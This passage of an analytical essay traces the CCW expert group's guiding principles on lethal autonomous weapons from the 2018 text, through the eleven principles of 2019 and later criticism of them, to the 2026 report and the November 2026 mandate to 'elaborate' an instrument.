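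The principles included the requested reference to ethics. In the opening sentence, the states affirmed that international law, "in particular" the UN Charter and international humanitarian law, should guide the Group's work, along with "relevant ethical perspectives". The British campaign group Article 36 (2019) welcomed the prominence of ethics, which it said states sometimes marginalised, but pointed out that the text did not recognise human rights law. The Group's full report, including the annex, mentions human rights law only in the summary of an expert's talk.

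The wording does not exclude human rights law, because "in particular" allows for other branches of international law and principle (g) refers to "other applicable international legal obligations". Austria could still argue that human rights law applied, and the United States and Russia had not conceded that it did. But the exchange was uneven, because a government can be held to a legal obligation, whereas states disagree about what ethics requires and no court enforces it.

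Austria had more success on Thursday in a smaller argument about which kinds of expertise the text should recognise. A few delegations wanted only military and technical expertise, while Austria and others wanted legal and ethical expertise included as well. In the final report, the Group encouraged states to bring "cross-disciplinary experts" and, where feasible, to include independent ethics reviews in weapons research.

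### Complaints about the chair

Acheson criticised Gill for introducing new vocabulary "at the eleventh hour". One new term was "human agency", although delegations had been discussing human control. Another was "intelligent autonomous systems", which covered more than the weapons in the mandate. The third was a "technology lighthouse mechanism", which, according to Acheson, no delegation understood. Delegates spent part of Thursday working out what the terms meant and proposing familiar ones instead.

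The complaint seems justified, since Gill had little time and used some of it on words that nobody had asked for. "Human agency" is not in the final report. The lighthouse is in the chair's summary, where its purpose is clearer. As part of a political declaration, a technology review could alert states to relevant developments. The idea was modest and might have met less resistance under a plainer name. "Intelligent autonomous" does appear in principle (i), on peaceful uses, where a broad term made sense.

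A more serious complaint was that many delegations had not expected to negotiate principles. Acheson writes that the principles were not a "pre-agreed outcome", and that confusion spread on Friday as states realised they were about to agree to text that could affect later work. Governments can use such documents to limit discussion, so delegations had to examine each sentence late at night.

Gill had announced the aim to the press on Monday, and the principles are unlikely to have been a complete surprise. The Non-Aligned Movement had submitted a paper of "general principles" in April, Brazil had submitted one on "areas of convergence" for August, and France and Germany wanted a declaration of principles. But a remark to reporters does not give delegations the notice they need to seek instructions from their capitals. Gill could have met the objection by circulating a list of principles between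 the April and August sessions, although this would also have given opponents four months to organise against particular lines.

He did not answer the complaint directly, but the summary he wrote for the annex contains a defence of the result. According to the summary, delegations "underscored the value added" of the principles as an "early harvest" that they could update as work progressed and that might also help people working on similar technologies outside the CCW. The word "Possible" in the title and the "without prejudice" clause also partly addressed the concern, since no state had accepted the principles as final.

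UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the outcome within days (United Nations, *Secretary-General welcomes consensus on possible guiding principles*, 2018). In September, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was dismayed that a few military powers were preventing progress towards a treaty. In November, however, Wareham (2018) thanked Gill on the campaign's behalf for a "substantive outcome" and called the principle on human responsibility its most significant part.

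### The mandate for 2019

States made two proposals for a stronger mandate. Germany wanted to keep the existing text and add that the Group would meet "with a focus on exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document". This would still have been a discussion mandate, but it would have committed the Group to working towards a document. Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted to replace the mandate with one to negotiate a binding treaty that would ensure "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of LAWS.

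Both wordings remain only in the chair's summary. In the agreed part of the report, the states mentioned a proposal for a negotiating mandate but described its aim as "human control", without the word "meaningful". As late as Thursday night, Acheson thought the recommendation might include a slightly stronger mandate, with the policy options annexed to it. The Group instead recommended ten more days under the existing mandate.

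Acheson and the Campaign both say that Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States blocked anything more. Boulanin and colleagues list the same five states but cite Acheson, so their list is not independent confirmation. Surber provides some, describing Australia, Israel, South Korea and the United States as wanting clearer common understandings before any new measures, and Russia as insisting on its own definition of the weapons. Australia's position is the least clear, because two days earlier Acheson had counted it among the supporters of a political declaration.

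Opposition to treaty negotiations also extended beyond these five. UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, reported that Britain told the Group it was "not prepared to move to a negotiating mandate". Japan preferred to continue the discussions, and several supporters of the Franco-German declaration considered a treaty premature. Even if the five had agreed to negotiate, Austria, Brazil and Chile would still have had to persuade these governments. Demand for a treaty persisted, and a record number of states supported negotiations when the Group finished another three years of work in September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

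The CCW's annual meeting on 21–23 November 2018 approved the Group's report and renewed the mandate. No state objected to further talks, but states disagreed about how long they should last. Some wanted twenty days to speed up the work, while others pointed to the cost for delegations. One suggestion in August had been to cut the talks to five days. The Group, including Russia, had recommended ten days by consensus twelve weeks earlier, but Russia now insisted on fewer, and the meeting settled on seven. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) called this "pitiful" and held Russia alone responsible. Gill's successor as chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, therefore had three fewer days than Gill had in 2018.

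## From ten principles to eleven, and what they have been used for

Gill's ten principles kept humans responsible for autonomous weapons but contained little about what those humans had to do. In 2019, under Gjorgjinski, the Group added a principle on human-machine interaction. It inserted the new principle as (c), relettered the old (c) to (j) as (d) to (k), and dropped "possible" from the list's title. The CCW's states endorsed the eleven principles at their annual meeting that November and annexed them to the meeting's report. They also kept the clause "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so the commitment was no firmer than before.

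### The eleventh principle

Under principle (c), human-machine interaction "should ensure" that any use of these weapons complies with international law, in particular IHL, and it may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. The principle also provides that states should decide on the "quality and extent" of this interaction by considering factors including the operational context and the capabilities of the weapons system as a whole.

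The life-cycle stages come from Gill's sunrise slide. "Quality and extent" also roughly matches the kind and amount of human involvement, which he had separated in his table of phrases. The principle uses neither "control" nor "judgment", so neither side had to give up its preferred word. The principle's second sentence, which emphasizes context, suits the American view. States that wanted a treaty gained an agreed link between the human role and the legality of an attack.

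How much that link requires is unclear. Richard Moyes, in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), notes that "operational context" could mean a single attack or something as broad as use at sea. The anti-tank round that delegations discussed in 2018 would probably meet the principle on the broad reading, since people choose the target area before they release it. On a narrow reading, a critic could object that nobody can respond if civilians enter the area after release. Moyes calls the principle a useful addition, but only as a placeholder for more substantial work.

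### A political declaration with the same text

France and Germany had wanted a political declaration in 2018, and in 2019 they produced one outside the CCW. The Alliance for Multilateralism, a group of states that the two countries led, attached the eleven principles to a short declaration on LAWS. In it, the Alliance encouraged states to promote the principles worldwide and to work on "their further elaboration and expansion".

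As Moyes points out in the Article 36 commentary, this allowed France and Germany to argue that they had kept their promise, although the content of the principles had not changed. The original proposal had included a requirement for human control. The Alliance's declaration instead calls for future weapons to be firmly grounded in international law and "state-control". This is a much weaker demand, because a state can control a weapon that no person supervises. Still, the declaration gave the principles political backing that did not depend on the Group's next meeting.

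### Four charges against the principles

Moyes's commentary for Article 36 is the fullest criticism of the eleven principles, and its harshest passage concerns the one that Gill had worked hardest to secure. Moyes thinks principle (a), that IHL applies fully to these weapons, adds nothing because no state had argued otherwise. He suspects that delegations repeated it because they were relieved to have something incontestable to put in their statements. He also thinks it does some harm, because it looks comprehensive but leaves out human rights law.

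He is right that nobody denied the application of IHL. But China had tried to delete the same sentence in 2017, so the paragraph did settle a disagreement between delegations. The point about human rights law is stronger, because Austria and Costa Rica had asked for a reference to it and not got one.

The second charge is that principle (e), on the legality of new weapons, merely repeats an existing treaty duty. Moyes adds that the phrase "in accordance with States' obligations" avoids suggesting that the full duty binds states outside Additional Protocol I. He sees more promise in principle (g), on risk assessment, because it has no such qualification. States could read it as covering cumulative harm from a type of weapon as well as harm in individual attacks. However, it applies to any weapon and was not written with autonomy in mind.

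Moyes spends longest on principle (h), the compromise that replaced "benefits" in 2018. He accepts that some technologies may put civilians at less risk than older weapons do, but he wants states to make that comparison explicitly, whereas the principle concerns "upholding compliance" with the law. He argues that commanders can already comply because they can always call off an attack, and that the states promoting the idea do not admit that their forces currently break the law. It is therefore unclear what problem the technology would solve. The argument is convincing, though Moyes goes a little far in calling the principle a tacit endorsement, since states agreed only to give "consideration" to such uses.

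His last general criticism is that the principles are not policy, and nothing in the text contradicts him. The principles guide "the continued work of the Group", and two of them refer to "potential policy measures" that states had yet to craft.

Moyes does think it useful to affirm that accountability cannot pass to machines. He notes that some opponents of the weapons forget this when they complain that a machine could not judge proportionality, since the law puts that duty on people. For the same reason, he finds the warning against anthropomorphizing useful. He also thinks principle (d), on the chain of command, answers the claim that autonomous weapons necessarily create an accountability gap. But he identifies a harder case that neither (b) nor (d) covers, in which an institution might authorise a system with so much scope for action that its commander is formally accountable for results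 they could not reasonably be held responsible for.

### The case for starting with principles

Gill's account of why multilateral forums struggle with digital technology is a partial answer to the charge that the principles are not policy. Such forums typically meet once a year, for a few days to a few weeks, and a treaty takes many years to negotiate, while a digital technology can change a great deal in a year. The technology is also hard to regulate by type, because whether a digital tool is a weapon depends on its context, and people can copy, adapt and recombine it endlessly. Controls on nuclear material work partly because there are few ways to produce it, and Gill sees no practical equivalent for autonomous weapons. Governments could in theory restrict research funding, datasets or computing capacity, but he considers it impossible to envision how they would prevent military use in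 practice. He recommends a tiered approach to norms and a role for other actors besides states.

General principles fit this reasoning well. States can agree on them before they agree on a definition, and can add to them later, as they did in 2019.

This reasoning works better against a treaty that lists banned devices than against treaties in general. States could write a general duty of human control into a binding protocol, and that duty would not become outdated any faster than a principle. Slow forums also take a long time to improve their principles, so the success of the approach depends on whether later agreements built on the 2018 text.

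### From principles to a draft instrument

In 2020 states submitted national commentaries on how to put the principles into practice. The exercise favoured governments that relied on existing law, since they could present their own procedures as implementation. Moyes had warned Article 36's readers about this a year earlier, writing that British and Australian papers described broad systems of supposedly effective bureaucratic mechanisms without answering the central questions about autonomy.

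The Group met three times in 2021 but failed to agree on substance, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It then met for ten days in 2022. The parties were to choose the chair by a written silence procedure, under which a nomination succeeds unless a state objects (United Nations, 2022). The 2022 report again listed policy options without choosing one. Four were much the same as those in Gill's 2018 report, and the new one was to prohibit and regulate the weapons on the basis of IHL. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach because states would ban the systems that cannot comply with the law and regulate the rest.

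In 2023 the parties told the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Group still had no mandate to negotiate, but it now had to produce the contents of a possible agreement, building on its own earlier conclusions. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the work from 2024 to 2026 and had thirty days of formal meetings, twice as many as Gill had. He used a rolling text, a single draft that a chair revises after each round of comments.

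By late 2025 the draft had five parts and was much more detailed than the principles. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, dated 18 December 2025, contains formulations on which the Group had "provisionally found consensus", with the caveat that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

| Principle of 2019, in short | Rolling text of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| (a) IHL applies fully | Kept, with new bans on using LAWS that cannot comply with IHL or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires |
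| (b) Humans remain responsible | Kept in very similar words |
| (c) Human-machine interaction should ensure compliance | Sharpened to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with a list of measures |
| (d) Accountability and chain of command | Sharpened, with individual accountability and internal investigation of incidents |
| (e) Legality of new weapons | Extended to significant modifications, but with "should" in place of "must" |
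| (f) Security, terrorism and proliferation | Mostly dropped, apart from a provision against transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL |
| (g) Risk assessment | Sharpened, with realistic testing and measures against bias |
| (h) Using the technologies to uphold IHL | Dropped |
| (i) No anthropomorphizing | Dropped as such, though the text notes that IHL puts obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines" |
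| (j) No obstacle to peaceful uses | Dropped |
| (k) The CCW as an appropriate framework | Dropped, apart from a bracketed reference to the treaty's scope |

The largest change was to (c). Among other measures, states should limit a system's types of target, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of attacks it can carry out by itself. States should also ensure that people can deactivate the system in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself. It should not be able to change its mission significantly, for instance through machine learning during an operation, without human intervention. A commander could check a weapon against this list, but not against the phrase "quality and extent".

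Moyes's judgments hold up fairly well against the table. The principles he found least useful, such as (h) and (j), mostly disappeared, while (b), (c) and (g) developed. The exception is (a), which he thought empty but from which the drafters derived their prohibitions, by spelling out which weapons a state cannot use if IHL applies in full. This supports the case for building up agreement over time, although states' own proposals after 2018 contributed much of the detail.

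### The last week of August 2026 and after

In den Bosch avoided one of the mistakes for which critics had blamed Gill. According to UNODA's list of documents, he circulated a draft of the final report on 7 July 2026, nearly eight weeks before the last session opened on 31 August, which gave delegations time to consult their capitals. Even so, Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. More notice in 2018 might have made the bargaining fairer, but probably not easier.

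The argument over verbs also returned. The December draft said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing" or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. On 3 September, In den Bosch told delegations he had deleted the paragraph. As transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some of them rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned against weakening it further.

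The Group also removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrowed the text from international law in general to IHL. It adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed. Human Rights Watch found the result significantly weaker than the drafts and named Russia and the United States among those responsible.

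On some of these points the 2026 report covers less than Gill's principles did. In 2018 the same states accepted "relevant ethical perspectives" as a guide for the Group and agreed that risk assessment should be part of design and development. Moyes's complaint about human rights law also remains unanswered.

The Group made progress on the human role and on the description of the weapons, two subjects it had failed to resolve in 2018. Human Rights Watch welcomed the affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. Türkiye immediately limited what it had accepted, saying in its closing statement, transcribed by the United Nations, that the references to human control and judgment set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct human control. Russia agreed that human control was important, but wanted each state to decide on its form.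 Former opponents of "human control" thus came to accept it partly because they did not think it obliged them to change anything.

The new characterization replaced the nine competing descriptions in Gill's final summary. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari calls it a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that supplies a missile battery with useful but unnecessary data. The final wording requires only that the parts operate together. In den Bosch maintained that the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this because the relevant combination in a network of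 sensors and weapons may change from one attack to the next, and a state might have to review equipment that is not a weapon.

The principle that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines held up well through all these negotiations. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, welcomed the draft's recognition of it in *Box V* (2026). But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wanted a future treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and no version of the principles had come close to that.

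### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The Group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", the same reservation that states had attached to the principles in 2018. It left the conference to decide the next mandate. Support for a treaty was by then much easier to count than in Gill's time. In September 2025 Brazil had spoken for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporters, including 70 of the CCW's High Contracting Parties, a majority.

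Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts the bargaining at the November conference and is critical of the outcome. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegations had put its main provisions in square brackets. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand, and during the night the proposed protocol became an "instrument" of unspecified legal status. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by half past three. States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

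This mandate goes further than Gill's, which was to explore options and make recommendations, because the Group must now work on an instrument. But it does not settle whether the instrument will be binding, and any state can still block it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will run until 2028.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that discussing the weapons in another forum would be counterproductive. Principle (k) does not settle whether states should use another forum, because in 2018 and again in 2019 they called the CCW "an appropriate framework" without saying it was the only one.
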